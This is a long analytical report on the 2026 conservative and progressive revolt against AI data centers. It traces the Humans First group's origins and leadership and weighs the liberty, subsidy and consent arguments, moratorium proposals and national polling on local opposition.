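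Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking Humans First with his followers on X. In the essay, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists had created the group to sell regulation to the right. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, and they fund much AI safety work. Schachtel also claimed they had picked Allen to give the group conservative credentials. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

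Allen was using the slogan before the talks with CAIS began, which supports him on this point. But CAIS staff turned the idea into an organization.

### The split in April

Exactly a month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. The left coalition was to become a separate group. McCoy worked on the separation and then left. It was still unfinished in August.

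Kremer said the two sides could not work together in practice. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), adding that even their vocabulary differed. She told Transformer that organizers need the trust of their own supporters, which is hard to keep when the group has official ties to people who voted the other way.

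An article Kremer published in The Washington Times (2026) on 8 April, shortly before the split, is good evidence of the difference in vocabulary. In it she addressed MAGA, Trump's political movement, as "our movement", accused technology billionaires of silencing conservatives over the 2020 election and COVID, and called her opponents "globalists". This language would probably have been out of place at the church in Manhattan.

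Vocabulary alone doesn't explain why the group had to break up. It already had two coalitions with separate leaders, and Transformer saw little practical difference between that and two separate groups. A formal split mainly affects whether each side can be blamed for the other. Transformer concluded that conservative criticism had played a significant part, because critics such as Sacks had influence with Trump, and Trump distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. This fits Kremer's point about trust, since a conservative who had read Schachtel's essay would have had little reason to trust the group when one of its two coalition leaders had helped organize events for Harris.

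Allen left because of the split. He had voted for Trump but wanted the group to stay outside both parties. He admitted to Transformer that this might be "a pipe dream".

The group that remained hired six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns or the wider MAGA movement. Chris Barron, who spoke to the press about the July protests, had been a media surrogate for Trump in 2016. Ken Mayo, a contractor who works on coalitions, had run field operations for Trump's campaign in the Florida primary. Gaitens had been a Trump delegate, and another adviser, Sarah Makin, had worked in the first Trump administration. The Texas director, Cathy Latham, was one of the Georgia Republicans who signed documents falsely certifying that Trump had won the state in 2020.

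After the relaunch, conservative critics continued to call the group a front for effective altruists, and some of the more pro-business ones began objecting to Kremer as well.

### Was Kremer a co-founder?

Reuters called Kremer the co-founder of Humans First, and *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) described it as "the group she founded". But Transformer reported that CAIS staff had started the project and then recruited her.

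Transformer is almost certainly right. It named the people who incorporated the group, and in March both NBC News and Spitfire News gave Kremer's title as director of conservative coalitions, with McCoy as her counterpart on the left. Kremer told the Washington Examiner in May that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined. She had a motive to say this, since it distanced her from CAIS's donors, but it would still be odd for a co-founder to describe herself as joining a group that already existed.

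Transformer has a possible conflict of interest because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded CAIS. This is unlikely to have distorted its account of how AI safety researchers sought a conservative to lead their campaign, since that account helps their critics more than it helps CAIS.

Kremer can be called a co-founder only in a loose sense. She joined before the public launch and has led the conservative version of the group since it began.

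### The May letter

The new Humans First initially campaigned on AI models. On 18 May 2026, Axios reported on a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies asked the president for an executive order requiring testing, evaluation and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before their release.

The letter compared the task to controlling nuclear material and certifying aircraft. It argued that AI systems that can help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserve "the same seriousness and care". It also criticized "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quoted its claim that no private company should have "unilateral authority" to release technologies that could profoundly affect national security.

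Bannon was the best-known signer. About three dozen of the others were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, so they made up more than half of the list. The label "Trump allies" fit some of the other signers only loosely. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has pushed for AI regulation for years, and Steinhauser, who had recommended Kremer for her job. The letter added religious and populist support to demands that AI safety groups were already making, which is roughly what CAIS had wanted from Humans First.

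The White House was least likely to accept the demand for government approval of AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). But Axios reported that even the officials who favored testing had backed away from the idea of government approval.

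Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, three days after the letter became public. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives, and signed a narrower version on 2 June. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order asks some companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order explicitly states it is not intended to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

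Kremer claimed the order as a win. It went further than Trump's earlier hands-off policy, but it left out the letter's central demand, and the White House had been considering its options before the letter appeared. Sacks and the executives seem to have had more influence on the final text than the 60 signers did.

### The turn to data centers

Just over two weeks later, Humans First announced the July protests. Kremer told Axios that data centers angered conservative voters more than any other issue, and in her statement she opposed both the buildings and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them".

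Kremer had already raised the subject in her April article, where she wrote that people at the Conservative Political Action Conference in Dallas told her about hyperscale data centers coming to their communities and the rising cost of electricity. She listed those complaints before lost jobs and children harmed by chatbots.

Her account of why she took up AI has changed with the campaign's focus. In May, when she was calling for tests of AI models, she told the Washington Examiner that stories of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. In June, a month before the protests, the Washington Post profile traced her interest to news of protests against data center construction in 2024, where the protesters' anger at elites had reminded her of the Tea Party. Both accounts can be true, but they don't show which concern came first.

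Data centers suited Kremer's skills far better than AI models did. People worried about an untested model can sign a letter but have no obvious place to protest, whereas a data center has a physical site, neighbors and a county commission that has to vote on it. By the spring, more than 800 local groups were already fighting one. Humans First also kept its earlier aim. Four days after the protests, Kremer was meeting lawmakers in Congress, and Transformer reported that she was arguing for AI safety as well as against data centers.

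Much of the campaign reused Tea Party tactics from 2009. The Tea Party had also grown through rallies held in many towns on the same day, organized by local volunteers around a broad national complaint. Humans First then announced a bus tour for September, a tactic Kremer had used with the Tea Party Express and Women for America First. She also pressed her own party again, accusing Republicans of giving big technology companies a "free pass". In her April article, she wrote that establishment politicians and "monied interests" had tried to co-opt the Tea Party once they saw they couldn't stop it, and warned that technology billionaires were now trying to do the same with MAGA.

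The Tea Party Express could frighten Republican politicians because it endorsed candidates and campaigned for them. Humans First may be unable to do the same. By March it had applied for tax-exempt status as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which would let it tell voters that data centers matter but bar it from supporting or opposing candidates.

Kremer's policy positions have changed more than her methods. When she ran for Congress in 2017, she promised to cut "government regulations that stifle job growth". In May 2026 she asked the federal government to decide which AI models companies may release.

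## The organizers' case: consent, subsidies and liberty

Humans First calls the data center build-out "unaccountable" and an "unacceptable infringement on our liberty", Reuters reported. The appeal to liberty is surprising in a zoning dispute, because if a farmer wants to sell land to a company, American conservatives would usually defend the farmer's liberty to sell.

The group therefore needs to explain how a private land deal takes away anyone else's freedom. It gives most of its explanation in Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, the website for its data center campaign, and Kremer has supplied more in interviews. The argument goes roughly like this:

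1. Residents have a right to decide what their community becomes.
2. NDAs and shell companies stop them from using that right, because nobody can consent to a project they haven't heard of.
3. Tax breaks and utility charges make them pay for the project anyway.
4. Companies are therefore forcing data centers on people, and the build-out is not a free market.

When Kremer launched her bus tour in August, she stressed the money, arguing that residents were subsidizing wealthy corporations without having a voice (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, Fox News). The conclusion about free markets is partly a reconstruction. Humans First writes that companies are "imposing" data centers, and other conservatives have explained in more detail why they don't consider the result a market.

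### What "unaccountable" and "liberty" mean here

The liberty Humans First defends is mostly self-government. The group claims a "fundamental right of every American to protect their community and their state". People can only use such a right together, by voting and lobbying elected officials, so it differs from an individual's right to be left alone.

"Unaccountable" means the people who decide don't answer to the people who will live beside the building. Nobody elected the developer, and an official who has signed an NDA can't tell voters what is coming. "They just woke up one day and found out," Kremer told Reuters. Protesters in Atlanta carried signs reading "Georgia never voted for hyperscale AI data centers." Humans First uses the phrase "informed consent" on its website, a term from medicine, where a patient must know the risks before agreeing to treatment.

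The conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson has complained about a similar lack of choice. He said on a podcast that people tell him data centers are inevitable and that "I can't have electricity or water because the machines need it". The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* quoted the remark on the eve of the protests.

Kremer went further, telling Transformer that technology companies had "bought off everybody in Washington DC" and had now worked their way down to county commissions. She told the news agency AFP, in an interview published by NDTV, that they had "built a moat around the White House". Neither article gives an example of a commissioner who took money. The argument about consent doesn't depend on one, because an honest official can keep information from voters by signing an NDA.

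A few opponents of data centers have been arrested. In Claremore, Oklahoma, the city had Darren Blanchard arrested and charged with trespassing after Blanchard spoke a few seconds past a three-minute limit at a city council meeting about a proposed data center, 404 Media reported. In Emporia, Kansas, a city commissioner ordered the arrest of Lux Claridge for clapping. Claridge, who had come to speak against a 1,000-acre data center, defended the right to clap in 404 Media's interview *Clapping Is a First Amendment Right*.

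These arrests are good evidence that some local governments treat objectors badly, but they are awkward for Humans First, which wants those governments to have the final say.

### The landowner's liberty

A family in northern Kentucky refused a developer's offer of $26 million for half of their 1,200-acre farm. *The Small-Town Revolt Against Big Tech* (Etelson, 2026) quotes Delsia Bare as saying, "Stay and feed the nation." Opponents of data centers naturally admire the decision, but the family had the same right to accept. A conservative who respects their choice has to explain why a neighbor who wants to sell shouldn't be allowed to.

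The strongest conservative objection to the organizers' case is that a council that blocks a rezoning uses government power to stop a sale between two willing parties. The farmer may lose a great deal of money because the neighbors want the land to remain a field. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at UCLA, told AFP that the revolt reminded her of protests against low-income housing. Free-market conservatives have long criticized zoning for giving neighbors that sort of veto.

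Some have said much the same about data centers. Springman (2026) blamed the opponents in *Data Centers Aren’t the Problem. Scarcity Politics Is*, a column for the conservative site Townhall. The Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated* said, "Conservatives should not apologize for growth," and warned that China was not hesitating to build. By August 2026 the argument had reached the courts, where lawsuits claimed that data center moratoriums were unconstitutional, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026). A claim based on property rights alone would face difficult precedents. The Supreme Court has let local governments zone land since 1926, and in 2002 it ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property.

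Precedent settles what a council is allowed to do, but a conservative can still think zoning is unjust. The organizers and their allies have three replies.

One reply is that a farmer may sell to anyone but has no right to a buyer whose project taxpayers are helping to fund. C3 News Mag's *Foreword for Speed to Power* reports that a handful of fiscal conservatives have compared data centers to taxpayer-funded sports stadiums. In Port Washington, the city created a $458 million tax district for a data center, and the result is hard to call a free market. But the remedy for a bad subsidy is to end it, and a company that asks for no tax break can accept this reply and still build.

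Another reply is about electricity. A household can't choose which company runs the wires to its house, so it can't avoid its utility's charges. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argues that monopoly utilities spread the cost of new substations and power lines over every household and small business they serve, which "socializes the costs of Big Tech's growth while privatizing the gains." Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point in remarks carried in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026): "You should not have to pay one dime more in utility costs." Even the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that considers large data centers essential to American leadership in technology, urges "great care" over who pays for their energy infrastructure.

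This reply would defeat the landowner's objection if data centers raise other people's bills, because the farmer and the developer would then be making a deal partly with someone else's money. Whether they do varies by utility. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have signed Trump's ratepayer-protection pledge, which commits them to cover the cost of the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need. Keeping the pledge everywhere would resolve most of the complaint about utilities. However, a pledge is easier to break than a regulator-approved rate, and only seven companies have signed this one.

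The organizers' last reply is about harm to neighbors from noise, diesel fumes and water use. Owning land has never included a right to harm the people next door, and courts have heard nuisance cases between neighbors for centuries. This is the organizers' best answer, because it applies even to a project that takes no subsidy and pays its full power bill. But it justifies less than many protesters want. If the harm is noise, the natural remedy is a noise limit or compensation, and a developer who meets the limit should be able to build. The argument also doesn't cover objections to the building's purpose. Ivan DelSol, of the Imperial County protest, called it "dystopian" to use so much fresh water for AI, but would presumably have objected less to a farm using the same amount.

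The organizers' strongest claim is about secrecy. A private buyer may have good reasons to hide its name from a seller, but a landowner's right to sell doesn't include a right to have public officials hide the buyer from voters. "No informed consent" is still an overstatement in places that hold a rezoning hearing, because residents there find out before the vote, though usually late, which is a real grievance.

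A community has a legal right to decide what it becomes, but the majority exercises that right through a council. The farmer who wants to sell is a resident too and may be outvoted. Making people pay for a project is coercive in the sense that any tax is, but so is forbidding a sale, so "coercion" doesn't describe only one side's conduct. Humans First has a good case that many data centers don't come out of a free market. That mainly supports changing the terms on which companies build, and is a much weaker reason for a town to refuse a company that accepts the new terms.

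### What the organizers want

The demands mostly concern the terms on which data centers are built. Humans First says every community has "the right to fight for transparency, a fair deal ...". The organizers who spoke to Reuters also asked for community benefits, such as well-paying union jobs, and a way to hold developers accountable for broken promises. The request for union jobs is unusual for a group of Trump supporters and probably came from some of the local hosts.

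Transparency is the clearest demand. It would at least let officials name the developer and publish its plans before they vote. Accountability could mean a contract under which a company repays its tax break if the jobs don't appear. "A fair deal" is much vaguer. The Blaze's column quotes an official in Chandler, Arizona, who told a developer to show "what's in it for Chandler" or end the conversation. That is a sensible way to open a negotiation, but a county would still have to decide what to ask for and when to walk away.

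Humans First describes itself on the site as "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium. Local control gives it a principled reason, because a national halt, like a federal order to build, would take the decision away from towns. It also has political reasons. Democrats have led the best-known efforts to stop construction statewide, and a group campaigning for an "America First AI policy" can't easily call for the United States to stop building while China continues.

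The position is less clear below the national level. A county that halts approvals for a year is exercising local control, and the site's phrase "their community and their state" seems to imply that New York has the same right. Kremer, who opposes moratoriums like New York's, can consistently think that New York was entitled to adopt one but was wrong to do so. But the protesters in Spring Hill who wanted a permanent ban might reasonably wonder whether Humans First supports them.

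The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee saw the appeal of this middle position. In a memo that Fortune (2026) described in August, it suggested that voters might prefer a candidate who would allow a data center only if the community approved it in a local vote and the data center paid for its own power, water and other utilities. Those conditions are more precise than anything on Humans First's own list, and a Republican who backs construction could accept them.

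Critics on the left doubt that local control protects anyone. In the Salon article *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, Liu (2026) argued that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. A county with a part-time board and one planner has to bargain with a company that employs hundreds of lawyers. Kremer's own claim that technology companies have bought off county commissions strengthens this objection, because if she is right, local control gives the decision to people already on the company's side.

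A right to protect one's community also doesn't help much when a neighboring community makes the decision. Utilities spread their costs over whole service areas and rivers run through several counties, so a town can approve a data center and leave its neighbors with some of the burden. The Union residents who live beside the Kenilworth site are in that position.

### From data centers to human extinction

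The Humans First site also lists seven "risks of AI": mass surveillance, job loss, "endangering our children", "endangering our values", economic disruption, national security risk and existential risk, meaning the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. According to the site, companies are now training the systems that pose these risks "in facilities your community didn't agree to host."

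The order of the list probably reflects its audience. Surveillance comes first and extinction last, although CAIS, where Humans First began, is best known for a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI. Humans First's May letter to Trump covered more technical topics, including threats to financial systems, election integrity and biosecurity, according to WCBM. Kremer puts the case more simply for a general audience, telling AFP that "there are more regulations on a ham sandwich" than on AI.

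Both halves of the campaign raise the issue of consent. The May letter's attack on "unelected elites" is the complaint about NDAs on a much larger scale. Jason Hausenloy, the policy lead at CAIS, told Transformer in a personal capacity that "we don't want the elite to go and make all these decisions". Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly describes the local backlash as a fight over whether democratic institutions or the owners of AI infrastructure will hold power.

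The practical connection is much weaker. None of the demands would make an AI model safer. A quiet data center that local voters had approved and that paid for its own electricity could train the same systems as one that a county had approved in secret. A long national moratorium might at least slow AI development by limiting computing power, but Humans First opposes one. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call the local grievances legitimate but fear that a focus on data centers obscures the growing political and financial power of AI companies.

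Humans First appears to be using opposition to data centers to build support for testing AI models. Kremer told Transformer about an AI Policy Institute poll in which 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails on AI. If those people come to a rally about data centers, some may later support testing too.

Local protesters shared only some of the wider worries. Eva Cardona organized the protest in Tyler, Texas, because she had been hearing about "unregulated AI" and was alarmed by its rapid growth, a concern close to the Humans First message. Renee Spaziani said in Kenilworth, "My focus is on opposing the data center." She also talked about liberty ("My rights are being stripped away from me"), but she saw the data center itself as the threat. A sign in Fredericksburg, Virginia, read "We thrive on water not data." No protester mentions extinction in the reports by Reuters and Transformer.

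Of the risks on the list, surveillance seems to be the one that the national campaign and local groups most readily share. Karen Feridun, an environmental activist who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that activists saw police monitoring of their movement as an attempt to intimidate them. The monitoring was feeding fears that the AI in data centers would make wider domestic surveillance possible. Feridun's group has no evident tie to Humans First, so at least some opponents came to this worry independently.

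### A second Tea Party?

In her statement announcing the protests, Kremer invoked "the spirit of the Tea Party" and compared "the disconnect between the elites and the base" in 2009 with the dispute over data centers, Axios reported. The comparison benefits her because it makes her the natural leader, but parts of it are fair.

Both movements grew out of local meetings, and both were angry about public money going to large companies. The companies in 2009 were mostly banks and carmakers that had received bailouts, while those in 2026 are technology companies with tax breaks. Both movements also attacked Republican leaders for ignoring their own voters, and polling gives Kremer some support on this point. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their local area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's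 program on climate change communication, could not recall another chart in which conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were.

Many of these voters live in rural areas, where Trump needs votes. His share of the rural vote rose from 59% in 2016 to 69% in 2024, according to Pew figures that AFP cited. Mullin told AFP that rural people already felt "ignored or neglected by regular politics" and that data centers were activating a "feeling of siege and resentment". Much of the Tea Party's support came from people who felt the same way.

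The two movements mostly want opposite things from government, however. The Tea Party wanted lower taxes, less spending and fewer rules. The data center protesters want county boards to use their power over private land, and Humans First also wants federal officials to approve AI models. Opposition to subsidies is the only major demand that the Tea Party would have readily supported.

Kremer also finds it harder to blame Washington than she would have in 2009, when a Democrat was president and a conservative could oppose the government without criticizing a friend. In her speech on 6 January 2021, she said that the Tea Party had "morphed" into the MAGA movement. If so, her movement now holds the White House, where the prevailing view in May was that regulation of AI should stay light. She calls Trump's leadership "absolutely amazing" and blames the companies for keeping the president from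 hearing people's worries. Some protesters are less careful to avoid criticizing Republicans. In Charles Town, West Virginia, one chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate.

That account comes from a critic, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank. He counted 12 to 15 protesters at the peak and concluded in *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers* that there was "no evidence" that Humans First was a conservative organization. Two people in one town can't establish that, and the group's staff are plainly conservative. But the Tea Party's crowds were much larger and much more uniformly right-wing, and Humans First has not yet shown that it can draw such a crowd.

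Other writers have suggested different precedents. A columnist in The Washington Times (2026) called the revolt the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street "rolled into one". A RealClearWire article (2026) similarly described a left worried about the environment and a right that wants to be left alone, with both sides feeling cheated by big companies. It also cited the small-town activists in New Hampshire who spent years defeating the Northern Pass power line without a national movement behind them. *Trump Can’t Stop the Populist Uprising Against Data Centers* (Lehmann, 2026), published in The Nation, offered an older precedent, the fight against the robber barons more than a century ago.

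Lehmann's comparison to the Populists fits the grievances better than Kremer's to the Tea Party. The farmers who joined the Populist movement in the 1890s were angry at railroads for charging prices they couldn't escape and for having too much influence over politicians, and they asked the government to step in. Kremer took her methods from the Tea Party of 2009, but her complaints about monopolies and bought politicians are closer to the Populists' than to those of many Tea Party members.

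## Progressive and unaffiliated opponents, and where they part from conservatives

Humans First asks for better terms for building data centers, while the main progressive groups opposing the centers want construction to stop before terms are settled. Supporters of both positions turned out on 18 July, along with people who belong to no party. Polls suggest that most of the country also doesn't want a data center nearby.

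### The case for a halt

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, supported the moratorium bill that New York's legislature passed in June. Its argument is largely about timing. Seth Gladstone of the group told Engelfried that data centers had spread so quickly that "the only adequate response is to press the pause button." A town that signs a development agreement can't easily get out of it, as voters in Festus found, and rules adopted later mostly affect future projects.

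Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to apply the same idea nationwide. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. According to Third Way, a centrist think tank close to the Democrats, Sanders and other progressives want a moratorium both to slow the growth of AI and to reduce electricity prices. Humans First's demands on data centers would do little to slow AI.

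The environmental argument is the best reason to think that local control isn't enough. Residents can bargain with a developer over noise or water, but emissions from the power plants affect people who never had a vote. In Ashville, Ohio, for example, the village's deal with the developer EdgeConneX covered two data centers and a gas plant, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Tenbarge's Spitfire News report on the Kenilworth rally linked the wildfire smoke there to climate change and described an Indigenous community in Canada that had fled the fires by boat. A conservative could fairly reply that the same is true of any factory and that the usual remedy is to regulate the power plant, though that only helps if somebody does regulate it.

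Progressives also worry about who will write the rules. Stephanie Jordan, who opposes a data center for nuclear weapons research in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and Mary Armas, a high school student, wrote *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI* for In These Times. They say they aren't afraid of technology but won't accept "the version of AI these corporations are peddling." They point to the hundreds of millions of dollars that technology companies and their executives are spending on the midterm elections.

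If companies have that much influence, a halt has an advantage over ordinary regulation. Companies that can build while legislators argue benefit from every month without rules, but a halt would give them a reason to want the rules finished, because they couldn't build until then.

The labor argument is that a town gives up land and tax revenue for a building that may help replace the town's workers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in June, half of Americans said AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, 2026). But a halt to data center construction would also stop the building work, and some of the July organizers were asking for union jobs.

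A more basic problem with the national bill is that a Congress willing to halt construction until it passed safeguards could presumably just pass the safeguards. Supporters can answer, correctly, that a pause is easier to agree on than the details of regulation, but that also means the pause could last for years. Third Way doubts that the public wants a pause. In its poll, 43% supported building data centers under clear rules on reimbursing communities for water and electricity, and 41% opposed building them.

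### People without a party

In Imperial County, the left-leaning Ivan DelSol and others protested against a data center that could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year. The county's supervisors had voted unanimously in June to pause pending and future projects for at least 45 days, inewsource (2026) reported, and an advisory committee was to recommend zoning rules by January 2027. Since the protesters already had a pause, they were asking for something more lasting.

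Eva Cardona in Tyler and Renee Spaziani in Kenilworth are harder to classify politically, because neither woman's reason for protesting depended on a party's position on AI. Cardona was worried about AI itself and told Reuters that she wanted to do something "more hands-on" than post on Facebook, while Spaziani was concerned about the data center building.

Some progressives hesitated to take part because of Kremer. Those who emailed Spaziani beforehand had a reasonable concern, since Humans First could count every local rally in the total it advertised, whatever the signs said. Some liberals brought anti-Trump signs to the July protests. When critics on the right complained, Humans First spokesman Chris Barron replied that converting people into Republican voters had been among "the foundational building blocks" of MAGA, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*. His reply may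 have reassured conservatives, but it was close to what the progressives had feared.

Spaziani answered that Kenilworth needed the attention. This was probably the right choice for a group that reporters had ignored, since none of the protesters had to endorse Kremer's views on anything else.

### What the polls asked

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans opposed to living near a data center ranged from 28% in a January poll to about 75% in an August one. Some of the difference comes from the answer choices. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose a data center "in your area" to support AI, with four answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose" and no neutral option. It found 71% opposed and 27% in favor (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

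Not everyone outside the much-quoted 14% who support local data centers opposes them. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported that 14% were in favor and 25% chose a neutral answer. Reuters/Ipsos also found that 14% would accept a data center in their community and 57% were opposed, which leaves nearly three in ten who were neither.

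A poll by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs, found that slightly more respondents supported (38%) than opposed (34%) a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Milltown recruited voters from online panels and oversampled five states with data center projects, but neither choice obviously explains why its result differs so much from those of other polls. The firm's work for AI labs is a reason to treat the result with caution.

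Later polls mostly found clear opposition. The news service Heatmap's August poll found the most, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) and a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) came out in October. The most recent poll is Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from 23 November.

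| Poll (2026) | People asked | Location in the question | Opposed | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2–18 March | US adults | your area | 71% | 75% | nearly two-thirds |
| Milltown Partners, 10–20 May | 6,872 registered voters | near your home | 34% | – | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 8 June | 4,531 people | your community | 57% | two-thirds | half |
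| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | your area | 61% | 69% | 54% |
| Heatmap, 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | near where you live | about 75% | – | – |
| CNBC, published 24 October | voters | within 10 miles | 63% | 80% | 40% (MAGA supporters only) |
| Politico, October | Americans | within three miles | 50% | – | – |
| Rasmussen Reports, published 23 November | voters | locally | 57% | – | – |

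Comparing different pollsters' results is a poor way to measure change over time, but two pollsters repeated their own questions and both found a sharp rise. Politico's figure rose from 28% in January to 50% in October, and Annenberg's from 49% in February and March to 61% by mid-July. Annenberg did nearly all of its interviewing before the protests, so Humans First's national day can't explain that increase.

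Opposition is common in both parties but stronger among Democrats. Headlines such as PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) make the parties sound closer than they are. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* reported that in July, Politico found 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed to a data center within three miles, compared with 33% of Trump's. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes had become more polarized over the previous six months.

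Kremer's audience is less opposed to data centers than the average voter. In the CNBC poll, 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data center within 10 miles, compared with 24% of all Republicans and Republican leaners. This is somewhat at odds with the finding, reported by Spotlight PA, that conservative Republicans are more opposed than moderate ones. One possible explanation is that people call themselves MAGA partly out of loyalty to Trump, who wants the data centers built. Still, more MAGA supporters were opposed than in favor.

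### Do only 8% of opponents live near a data center?

Milltown's poll also found that 8% of people who oppose data centers said they know of one near their home. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, repeated in Fortune the stronger claim that only 8% of opponents live near one, but the same article cites Pew's estimate that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center. Many people evidently live near one without knowing it, since an older data center can look like any other warehouse.

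Most opponents aren't reacting to a data center they can see or hear. Pew found that living near one has little effect on people's opinions of data centers, and Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents.

When opponents have no data center nearby, "what they oppose is AI," Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove. That is surely true of some of them, but Annenberg's results suggest it doesn't explain the recent rise in opposition well. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People who used AI almost every day were about as opposed (60%) as people who never used it (64%).

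Opponents also give more ordinary reasons. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI.

Milltown found more concern about money, with 67% of voters citing rising energy bills and 59% citing the prospect that companies would keep most of the gains from AI. Reuters/Ipsos found 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with little difference between the parties. People can more easily agree with a worry a pollster reads out than think of it unprompted, so Gallup's April survey is probably the better guide to what comes to mind first. The Milltown and Reuters/Ipsos polls are better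 evidence of what a campaign could get people to agree with.

### How many people want a moratorium?

Polls in Wisconsin and Oregon found that majorities of Democrats and Republicans supported a temporary halt. In an August poll by Marquette Law School, 67% of registered voters in Wisconsin favored a one-year ban on building data centers, including 83% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 53% of Republicans, according to WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). OPB (2026) reported almost the same result in Oregon: 66% overall, 77% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. Milltown's national figures were 49% for a moratorium and 16% against.

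Support for a moratorium looks much weaker when people can choose an alternative. Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters on 17–19 July, the weekend of the protests, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Given a choice between "clear rules" and a moratorium on all new data centers, 57% chose the rules and 23% chose the moratorium, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026).

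The question's wording helped the rules to win, because it described them as including transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, while the moratorium had no time limit or stated purpose. ARI was also promoting a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that resembled the winning answer. But the result fits with a poll described in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Support for statewide moratoriums in that poll softened if companies committed to paying for electricity and reducing local environmental damage. Many people who tell a pollster they want a halt seem to want it as a way to get rules.

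### New York's order and the bill behind it

On 14 July 2026, four days before the protests, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order imposing a one-year halt on data center projects that use 50 MW or more, roughly the demand of 50,000 homes. Annenberg describes the order as a pause in issuing permits, so projects that already had permits could presumably continue. The threshold exempts ordinary server rooms and the smallest hyperscale data centers.

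New York was the first state to impose a moratorium, but Governor Hochul had been a reluctant supporter. "This is a local decision for municipalities," she told reporters earlier in the year, according to Heatmap. Humans First makes almost the same argument against a national halt. Another Democratic governor, Janet Mills of Maine, had vetoed a statewide moratorium.

State senator Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive Democrat, wanted a stronger measure and had previously called for a three-year halt. After the order, she toured the state, including Republican areas upstate, to press Hochul to extend the one-year pause and sign Gonzalez's Responsible Data Center Development Act. The act would be harder to undo than the order, because a governor can withdraw an executive order alone but needs the legislature to repeal a law.

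Gay Nicholson, president of the environmental group Sustainable Finger Lakes, argued on a call with reporters that without the bill, small rural towns with few staff would be "at the mercy of an extractive industry". In Salon, Liu made much the same objection to local control. A state moratorium would spare such towns from having to refuse data centers themselves, but it would also overrule any town that wanted one.

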